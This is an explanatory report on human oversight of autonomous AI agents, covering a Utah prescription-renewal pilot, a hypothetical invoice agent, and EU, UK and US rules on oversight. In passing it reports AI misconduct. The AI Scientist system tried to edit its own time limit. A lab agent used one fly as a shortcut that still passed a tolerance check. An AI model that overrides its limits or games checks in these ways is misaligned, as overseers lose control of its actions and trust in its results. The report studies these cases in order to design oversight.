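# Human oversight requirements for autonomous AI agents in clinical and business settings

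## What an AI agent does and what a human can oversee

Human oversight of AI agents covers the ways people understand, watch, limit, stop or reverse what these systems do. An AI agent is a system that turns a goal into steps and carries them out through software tools, such as a web browser, a bank portal or a link to a pharmacy. A person supplies the goal, but the agent sets its own intermediate aims, or sub-goals, which makes it useful but also awkward to supervise.

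The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. This vagueness causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

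A chatbot answers questions, and the person who reads the answer decides what to do next. A fixed automated workflow takes actions, but a programmer has written every step and branch in advance. For example, a rule that pays any invoice matching its purchase order to the cent does the same thing every time, and anyone can read the rule to learn what it will do. An agent takes actions and also works out which actions to take. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describes a language model that interprets the goal and drafts a plan, joined to an "action layer" that executes the plan through tools, memory and outside services. Someone overseeing an agent must therefore check both that the tools ran without error and that the model chose the right actions.

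### Renewing a prescription

In January 2026 the state of Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system handles prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce described it in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed in October 2025 despite its title, the agent may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it and it is on a list of more than 170 drugs. The agent may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

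Suppose a patient wants more lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. An outside identity service first confirms who the patient is. The patient then uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label, and the agent reads the name, drug and dose from it. A misreading would affect every later step, so the agent compares the name on the label with the verified identity and turns the patient away if it cannot match them. Next it searches Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one at a different dose, it must escalate the case to a clinician instead of deciding it. A person comparing the photograph with the network record can easily spot a conflict, unless the conflicting prescription never reached the network.

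The agent then interviews the patient on eight topics: the exact medication, the condition it treats, whether it works, side effects, interactions with other drugs, recent medical changes and laboratory tests, allergies, and symptoms. The evidence is the weak point, because patients forget supplements and misremember test dates. One speaker in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but the system cannot. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats reliance on indirect and incomplete evidence, without ever observing the patient's condition itself, as a defining feature of medical agents. A physician who reads the interview afterwards can ask more questions, but is missing the same information unless he or she looks elsewhere. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy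 Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Doctronic's own proposal fairly points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient, so the alternative to the agent is frequently not a full examination.

Finally the agent applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or escalates. It could approve a renewal that a doctor would refuse, or mistake a complicated case for a routine one and fail to escalate it to a doctor. Several people can still step in. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes out. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it back to a physician, and the patient can ask for a physician at any stage. The system also logs every decision point. About three months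 after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

The contract sets much of this sequence, so the agent has less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. Its discretion is mostly in how it conducts the interview and judges the answers.

### Paying a supplier

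The business example is hypothetical and less tightly defined. A firm connects an agent to its invoice mailbox, purchase orders, accounts and bank portal, and tells it to pay suppliers correctly and on time. An invoice for forty office chairs arrives.

The agent reads the invoice and may mistake the subtotal for the total. Anyone who compares the extracted figures with the invoice will notice this error. The agent then looks for the matching order and delivery note, and finds that only 38 of the 40 chairs arrived. A fixed workflow would stop here, but the agent might write to the supplier, pay for 38, or decide that a shortfall of two chairs is acceptable. Each choice would be right in some firm, and this firm may never have told the agent which one it prefers. A manager can correct the agent's choice only if the record shows that the agent made one.

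Before payment, an email arrives under the supplier's name with a new bank account. An agent assigned to clear overdue invoices could update the supplier's record and pay a fraudster. A person could check the change by calling the supplier on a known number. It would be better still to set the agent's permissions (the data, tools and actions it may use) in advance so that it cannot change bank details. In the last step, the agent releases the payment and marks the invoice as settled. If the bank portal times out and the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and the duplicate will appear on the statement only after the money has left.

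### The gap between goal, plan and execution

Both examples show what Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap, the difference between what a user asked for and what the agent does. The gap can arise in planning, when the agent misreads the request or makes a wrong assumption about something the user left unstated, or in execution, when it departs from a good plan because a tool fails or the data look odd. A user who delegates to an agent hands over both the labour of the task and the discretion to decide what procedure to follow.

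A correct result is weak evidence that an agent worked correctly. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The lead researcher discovered the shortcut only when reviewing how the agent had worked, and described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". An invoice agent could likewise pay the right monthly total while charging half the payments to the wrong orders. The fly case shows that such failures occur, but it comes from a benchmark in a single laboratory and doesn't show how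 often they would occur in a clinic or an accounts department.

Human overseers also can't rely on a limit that an agent can rewrite, because such a limit is only an instruction. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

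### Before, during and after the action

A person can oversee an agent's action before, during, or after it. Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", a person must agree before the agent acts. Under live monitoring, or "human on the loop", a person watches the agent act and can step in. Under review after the fact, a person examines all or a sample of the completed actions. The reviewer is the person who does the checking in any of these arrangements.

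Of the three, only prior approval can stop a harmful action before any of it takes effect. If the Utah physician declines to sign, the renewal does not reach the pharmacy. But the reviewer relies on what the agent presents. If the approval screen lists only the supplier, the amount and a green tick, the reviewer cannot notice that the bank account changed yesterday. Approval also covers only the actions that trigger it, so a physician who signs off renewals will not learn from them about a patient whom the agent wrongly turned away.

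Oversight also depends on the reviewer's attention. A long run of good proposals encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and failures become harder to notice. A later section discusses experiments on how large this effect is in practice.

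Live monitoring suits work with many steps, where a person can catch an early mistake before it compounds. A manager who sees the agent misfile the third invoice can stop it before it misfiles hundreds more. Monitoring can do little about a single fast action, such as a transfer that goes through before anyone reacts, and it requires a person to follow a plan that keeps changing. Showing that person more data may not help. In the same laboratory, the lead researcher relied on a simple plot of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should alternate; if they didn't, an earlier step had gone wrong. But an offset of one video frame between two programming languages could attach every label to the wrong moment and still leave the plot looking plausible. For the invoice agent, a useful cue might be an alert whenever a payee's account differs from the one on the last payment, which would catch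 the fraud but miss the 38 chairs.

Review after the fact can find patterns, correct whatever is still correctable and stop a harm from being repeated, but it cannot prevent the first one. Thorough review is also slow. Passi and Singh cite a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, and an auditor would have had to read all of them to retrace the answer. They argue that asking the agent to explain itself is a poor shortcut, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

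Reviewing a sample of an agent's decisions saves time and is reasonably good at revealing a common fault, but it protects individual patients poorly. After the first two phases of the Utah pilot, the agreement provides for a monthly review of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals. If the sample is random and covers 10 per cent, each faulty renewal has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a physician. With ten faulty renewals, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent; with a 5 per cent sample, it is about 40 per cent. The chance of catching a fault is this high only if the physician recognises every fault in the sample.

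Much of the most effective control comes before the agent starts work, when someone sets its instructions and permissions. Passi and Singh call this steering. It is hard because the user must foresee what could go wrong, and a user who has to spell out every detail loses most of the benefit of delegating.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. They insist that this is a choice, since developers can require even a very capable agent to ask before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and traces the idea of such a scale back to an earlier ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely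 operated undersea vehicles.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts on the user's command | A clerk opens each invoice and asks the agent to extract the figures |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; the user can take over at any time | The clerk handles disputed invoices while the agent handles the rest |
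| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | The agent drafts a payment plan and asks which suppliers come first |
| 4 | Approver | Turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle or needs sign-off for a consequential action | The agent prepares every payment and waits for a manager to release the large ones |
| 5 | Observer | Makes all decisions; the user can read the logs and switch it off | The agent pays, and the manager reads the log |

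Level 4 matters most in debates about oversight, and Feng and colleagues leave two of its problems unsolved. Approvers may start to rubber-stamp requests over time. The agent also has to recognise consequential actions in order to ask about them, and it may not do so reliably.

The scale also needs care in a clinic because its "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. In Utah's pilot, the patient makes the request and a physician oversees the agent. Measured by the physician's role, the first phase is at level 4, because a physician signs off on every renewal. In the later phases, physicians see only escalated cases before the prescription goes out, and the other renewals move towards level 5. Zhu and colleagues offer a coarser scale for medicine, with assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous levels, and judge that no current system fully reaches the third.

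### Reach and reversibility

Autonomy concerns who decides. It is separate from what the agent can use or affect, which Feng and colleagues call agency and this report calls reach. Their example is an agent that runs unsupervised all day but has only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little reach. An agent that can use an entire bank portal but must ask before each click has wide reach and little autonomy.

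*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) gives an agent's reach its own five-level scale. At the lowest level, the agent only reasons over text that someone gives it. It then gains safe local tools, then read-only access to outside sources, then the ability to write drafts and other records that are easy to undo. At the highest level, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The paper adds that whether an action can be reversed does not depend on who authorised it. A transfer to a fraudster is as hard to recover when a manager approved it as when the agent acted alone. An action can also become irreversible over time. A pharmacy can cancel a renewal that is still on the shelf, but not after the patient has taken the tablets.

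A designer can therefore make an agent safer without adding a reviewer. Safin and Balta describe "write staging", in which the agent creates a provisional record and a separate step makes it final, so someone can delete a wrong payment while it is still a draft. They also describe fencing a tool so that the tool itself rejects forbidden requests. Where human judgement is necessary, they distinguish checkpoints, defined points at which the agent must always pause for a human decision, from escalation, in which the agent pauses only if it judges that it should not proceed. A checkpoint on changed bank details works even if the agent detects nothing suspicious. Escalation spares reviewers the routine cases, but the agent may confidently proceed when it should have stopped.

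Safin and Balta conclude that the fewer chances people have to correct an agent, the less it should be able to do. They base this on reasoning rather than measurement, offer their curves as qualitative aids, and leave empirical validation to future work.

### Where the views part

Most people who write about agents accept these distinctions but disagree about what follows from them. One view is that a qualified person must make certain decisions, however good the agent becomes. A second is that people should approve only risky or irreversible actions and leave the rest to the agent. A third is that an agent should start under close supervision and earn autonomy in stages as its record accumulates. A fourth is that the organisations that build and deploy agents should carry the burden because an individual reviewer cannot. These views overlap, and the Utah pilot draws on more than one. Their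 supporters disagree mainly about two factual questions, whether reviewers catch an agent's errors and whether agents stop and ask when they should.

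## What the law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act probably contains the most detailed legal text on human oversight. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its duties concern high-risk AI systems, a category that covers certain regulated products and listed uses. It divides those duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. Data protection laws in Europe, Britain and California give people rights that depend on how much a human was involved in a decision about them. How American medical device law applies to software depends partly on whether a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation. None of these laws has a separate oversight rule for AI agents, so lawyers have to apply older categories to systems that plan and act.

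### What Article 14 lets an overseer do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, allows controls that the provider builds into the system and controls that the provider specifies for the deployer to carry out. These controls must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

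Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing and border control. For other systems, the provider can choose between prior approval and live monitoring. Review after the fact would probably not be enough on its own, because the overseer must also be able to interrupt the system while it runs.

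The article then lists what the design must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, for reasons given later in this section, but applying the list to it reveals the same weaknesses as in the renewal agent.

An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do. The physician who oversees renewals needs to know that the agent cannot take a blood pressure and that a conflicting prescription may be missing from the pharmacy network. The accounts manager needs to know whether the agent can change a supplier's bank details. Connecting a new tool changes what an agent can do, so a description that was accurate at purchase may be wrong a month later.

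The overseer must also be able to monitor the system and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This is fairly easy to apply to a fixed workflow but harder to apply to an agent. If a manager never decided how to handle a short delivery, they have no baseline for judging whether the agent's choice was unexpected. In a clinic, the physician can check the final decision against prescribing guidelines, but no comparable standard exists for how the agent should word its interview questions.

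The article's wording on automation bias is weaker. The design must enable reviewers to "remain aware" that they may over-rely on the output, but the article sets no measure of whether they resist doing so. A training session and a warning on the approval screen might satisfy the text even if a physician signs two hundred renewals without opening one. The article also singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions. An invoice agent that pays without asking makes no recommendation, but its manager can still over-rely on it by never reading the log.

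Another listed ability is interpreting the output correctly, which is difficult with an agent because it has many outputs. A reviewer who sees only the renewal agent's final approval can interpret it correctly and still miss a misread label, so the provider has to decide which intermediate results to show. Each review takes longer as more results are shown.

The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An overseer can easily refuse a proposed renewal or reject a draft payment, but it may be impossible to reverse an action the agent has already taken. The provider may therefore have to delay the final step so that the overseer has time to override it.

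Finally, the person overseeing the system must be able to intervene or halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to rest "in a safe state". An agent halted halfway through a task may leave things worse than before, whereas a machine tool is usually safe once it stops moving. For example, if a manager stops the invoice agent after it has sent a payment but before it has marked the invoice as settled, the next run may pay again. If a clinic stops the renewal agent on a Friday, patients whose requests were in progress may run out of medicine over the weekend. A safe stop would therefore need a record of half-finished work and a person to take it over.

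The Act's preamble is more specific about limits on the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of the passage, says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A recital helps courts interpret an article but creates no duty of its own. The AI Scientist, which tried to edit its own time limit, lacked such a constraint. The invoice agent would meet this standard if its permissions blocked changes to bank details, but not if it were only instructed not to make them.

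### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The Act sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no minimum review time per case.

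For prescription renewals, competence would mean that the clinician is qualified to judge the prescription. Training would also have to cover this agent's typical errors, since clinicians do not learn in medical school how often a system misreads pill bottles. Authority means that the clinician can refuse a renewal and get the agent suspended if it keeps making the same mistake. An accounts clerk who can reject a single invoice but has to persuade the IT department to stop the agent has only part of the authority the job needs. Support includes time, since a physician with ten seconds per renewal can do little real oversight.

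*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have met this duty. It argues that the evidence should include a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This is practitioners' advice rather than law, but a market surveillance authority could check each item. Spain's AI regulator has published a fuller guide, discussed in the section on testing oversight.

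Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

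The provider's instructions are a weak basis for overseeing agents. A provider can foresee how a clinic will use an image-reading tool, but the deployer of a general agent writes its goals, connects its tools and sets its permissions. Much of what the agent will do therefore depends on choices the provider never saw.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, as far as they control them, for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months. Six months may be too short in either example, because a duplicate payment might surface only in the annual audit, and a patient on repeated 90-day renewals might take the wrong dose for longer than that. The duty covers only the high-risk system's own logs, but reconstructing what an agent did also requires all the records it leaves in the bank portal, the mailbox and the pharmacy network.

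### Which agents count as high-risk

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, where the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The second is systems whose intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit, essential public services and law enforcement.

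On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of these rules, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission still presents them as drafts and plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

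Under the draft, a company cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission reasons that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it cannot change what a system is for. One example is a system that checks applications for sickness benefit and flags possible fraud. It is high-risk even though a human case handler investigates every flag, because the flag determines who faces delay and scrutiny. Another is a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's claim. It is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision, even though the handler remains responsible for it.

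Human involvement can still help show that a system's task is minor enough to be exempt, but adding a human role to a system that evaluates people does not exempt it. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that follows. For example, a tool that transcribes and summarises an interview with a benefits applicant is exempt if the case handler was present and can check the summary. A system that profiles people cannot be exempt, and a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

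Where several AI components together influence a decision about a person, the Commission would classify them as one system. The same would apply to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions". For example, if a public health service uses an agent to allocate home care, a module that translates foreign-language applications would be exempt on its own, but not once it feeds a module that ranks applicants by need. This stricter treatment would prevent providers from gaining exemptions by splitting one consequential decision into tasks that look harmless separately.

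The draft is somewhat inconsistent about how far this rule extends. One paragraph limits it to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose, and the next leaves room to exempt separable functions. A later paragraph seems to deny the exemption to any listed system that forms part of a complex interconnected system "such as agentic AI systems". The narrower reading of the rule fits the Act's purpose better, but providers cannot yet be sure of it.

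A provider's description of its product determines the product's intended purpose, which creates a problem for general-purpose agents. If sales materials and terms of service present an agent as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms of service would not help if the advertising promotes them. A deployer that uses an ordinary office agent to screen job applicants changes the agent's intended purpose, so it becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties as well as its own.

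A European version of the renewal agent would most likely fall into the high-risk category as a medical device. Under EU device law, software that informs treatment decisions generally needs assessment by an outside body. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, only a narrow group of devices may fall outside the category, such as some low-risk ones that their makers may certify themselves. The exemption for minor tasks does not apply to systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices. The agent could also fall under Annex III if a public authority used it to decide who may receive a healthcare service.

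The invoice agent, by contrast, may fall outside Article 14, even though it could empty a company's bank account. Annex III has no entry for paying suppliers, and the draft places a related system, which assesses companies' claims for reimbursement, outside the rules on public benefits. The product route does not cover the agent either, because the European Commission does not count billing controls as a safety function and excludes "purely financial loss" from the dangers that make a component safety-relevant. Classification depends on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not on the sum at stake, so Article 14 covers even a simple tool that ranks job applicants.

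### The postponed dates

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, has since been adopted and postpones both dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

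Medical device makers asked for a single compliance route under device law, not just a delay, and the European Parliament proposed a change along those lines. Machinery makers got such a change, but medical device makers did not. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, criticised this outcome for leaving overlapping obligations in place. Article 14 will therefore eventually apply to the renewal agent on top of the medical device rules.

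Systems on the market before the cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. The May draft still gives that date as 2 August 2026, the original starting date for the rules. An agent may get a new underlying model several times a year, but the draft's chapter on dates does not explain when this counts as a significant design change.

### When a person's part in a decision counts

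Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, with tighter conditions for health data. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

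The article's scope depends largely on the word "solely". European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that an organisation cannot avoid the article just by having an employee click "approve". They require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored a woman's likelihood of repaying debts, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender could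 not explain the score and the agency would not have to answer for the refusal.

The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, and it is unclear how far it applies when the reviewer and the agent belong to the same organisation. If its reasoning carries over, a physician's signature would not be enough to show that the physician made the decision. A court would look at how the physician reached it, and if the physician had agreed with the agent in nearly every case, a party could argue that the agent had decided. Such a high rate of agreement could also mean that the agent is usually right, so the rate alone is weak evidence.

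Britain put the test into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also loosened the law by letting organisations take significant automated decisions on most legal grounds, provided they inform people, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Decisions that use health data remain more tightly restricted, so a British renewal agent would gain less from the change than an agent that screens loan applications.

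California's privacy regulator wrote the most concrete rules on human oversight. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses without such a person generally have to give notice and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. These duties start on 1 January 2027. California's privacy law exempts much medical information that other statutes already protect, so the duties would have little effect on many clinics.

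A physician who reads the renewal agent's interview, compares it with the pharmacy record and is free to refuse would probably pass all these tests. A physician who sees only a name, a drug and a green tick would fail California's test and probably the others. Checking a sample afterwards is weaker still, because if a physician reviews 10 per cent of renewals, the agent has decided the other 90 per cent without any human involvement.

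Refusals need separate attention because a physician who signs off renewals does not see the patients the agent refuses. Under European rules, those patients would have a stronger claim to have faced a solely automated decision than patients whose renewals a physician signed off. A right to ask for a physician, as in Utah, would provide human intervention but would not by itself make the original refusal a human decision.

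### The line in American device law

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software can depend on what a clinician can check. Since 2016, a federal statute has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support or make recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

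The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Clinicians must still be able to review the recommendations independently. To make this possible, the software or its labelling should explain the intended use, the data it needs and how it reaches its recommendations, in terms the clinician can follow, and should point out missing or unusual patient data. The exclusion is poorly suited to urgent decisions because the clinician may have no time for this review.

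While a physician signs each renewal, the company could argue that the agent qualifies for the exclusion, as long as the physician sees the interview and the pharmacy record and can follow how the agent applied the guidelines. Once the agent sends renewals to the pharmacy itself, it no longer makes a recommendation to a health professional and cannot qualify, even if its code is the same. Losing the exclusion does not automatically make the agent a regulated device, because it must still meet the general definition of one and the FDA can choose not to enforce. But by removing the physician's review, the company may lose its best argument for staying unregulated. Utah's waiver covers state rules and cannot change federal device law.

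The FDA test also differs from the European one because it concerns what the software is meant to make possible. A product's status may therefore stay the same even if a physician who could review the basis for its recommendations never does. Under SCHUFA, that habit could make the agent's output count as the decision. The FDA guidance sets no separate test for agents that carry out decisions as well as recommend them.

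### What binds now

| Rule | When it applies | The renewal agent | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, stand-alone systems | From 2 December 2027 | Only for a listed use, such as deciding access to public healthcare | Outside, unless someone also uses it for a listed purpose |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, regulated products | From 2 August 2028 | Probably covered, as a medical device | Outside |
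| GDPR, Article 22 | Now | Covered where no person has a meaningful part | Rarely relevant |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Now | Covered, with tighter limits for health data | Rarely relevant |
| California's rules on automated decisions | From 1 January 2027 | Often exempt as medical information | Rarely relevant |
| US device law | Now | Depends on the clinician's role and the product's purpose | Outside |

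Some parts of the AI Act already apply to agents of every kind. Its transparency rules, in force since August 2026, generally require providers to design agents that talk to patients or suppliers so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system. These rules do not require anyone to oversee the agent. Separate national and state laws reserve certain medical and insurance decisions for a qualified person, and they can bind an agent's operator today regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

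The table's "rarely relevant" entry is open to argument because the GDPR protects individuals, including sole traders. An agent that withheld a freelance designer's only income for two months might affect her significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. But an agent that pays companies, orders stock or moves money between a firm's own accounts falls outside every oversight duty in the table, however much it can spend. The firm can therefore largely choose whether a person reviews a payment first. Contract law, accounting rules and the bank's authentication checks still apply, and the firm normally bears the loss if the agent pays the wrong account.

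## The view that a qualified person must make certain decisions

Several American states already require a person to make certain decisions, however accurate the available software is. Supporters of these laws would limit the requirement to decisions that can take away something important, such as treatment, insurance cover or a job. They want a qualified person to make those decisions even if an agent's record improves.

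### The case for reserving a decision

Much of the argument concerns the limits of an agent's information about an individual. The state senator who wrote California's law on insurance refusals argued, in a statement on the California State Senate website, that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and needs and can therefore reach wrong or biased decisions. Suppose an insurer's agent applies a rule that most patients leave a rehabilitation hospital after two weeks. One patient lives alone on the fourth floor of a building with no lift. A physician who learns this can decide that the rule does not fit, but an agent can do so only if someone has recorded those details and it treats them as relevant.

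Supporters also want someone to answer for the decision. A patient can report a physician to a licensing board or sue for negligence, so the physician has a personal reason to be careful, whereas an agent has no licence to lose. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the American Medical Association, which represents American physicians, lists accountability among the things that technology alone cannot provide.

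Finally, the patient or worker can question a person, supply a missing fact and perhaps change the outcome. Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, quotes Philip Bernard, a Texas physician, who warns that replacing a physician's decisions with an agent's would break down the patient-physician relationship. An agent can also hold a conversation, but Passi and Singh pointed out that its account of its own reasoning may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

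Better agents would weaken the argument about individual judgement. They would weaken the arguments about accountability and questioning less, because a patient may want someone to answer for a refusal even when it is correct. Much of the disagreement about this view is over how strong those two arguments are without the one about judgement.

### Refusing to pay for treatment

American health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, a process called utilisation review. The Texas Legislature restricted the use of software in this process in 2025 with SB 815, *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems*. The law bars "utilization review agents", the people and firms that carry out these checks, from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", which is a finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate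 or experimental. The ban covers health plans issued or renewed since 1 January 2026. The state insurance commissioner may inspect a reviewer's use of such systems at any time. Each refusal notice must give the clinical basis for the refusal and describe the criteria behind it.

The law is less clear about how much software may help a human reviewer. An earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have barred reviewers from using a system even to suggest a refusal or help make one. The final act omits those words and expressly allows the use of software for administrative support and fraud detection. An insurer could argue that its agent may recommend a refusal as long as a physician decides, but a patient could answer that a physician who adopts the recommendation without opening the file has let the system make the decision at least "partly".

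California's SB 1120, enacted in 2024, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024). The law covers health plans and disability insurers. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists its further conditions on software, including non-discrimination and openness to audit.

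The Texas ban applies only to refusals, so an insurer there can still let an agent approve requests in seconds. California may be stricter. According to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, SB 1120 requires a professional to decide medical necessity, which could include approvals. The Texas approach makes sense for insurance because a mistaken refusal can deprive the patient of treatment, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. Utah's prescription renewal pilot, by contrast, began with a physician checking approvals but not refusals. A wrongly approved prescription can injure the patient. A rule that fully protected patients would need a person to check both approvals and refusals, which would remove most of the time saved.

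### Clinical work and dismissals in California

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws of this kind. One of them, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. According to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*, these providers may not let AI independently perform a clinical function that legally requires a licensed professional, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Appointment reminders and other messages that involve no professional judgement are exempt. A California clinic could have the renewal agent interview patients and draft prescriptions, but could not let it issue them alone. It is less certain how the law would treat a technology company that serves patients directly but is not a clinic.

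The bill's wording became weaker as it moved through the legislature. The April version required providers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output and that a professional exercised independent judgement when approving one (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). By July, according to the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the amended bill, providers only had to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgement, and a physician can have the ability to refuse a renewal without ever using it.

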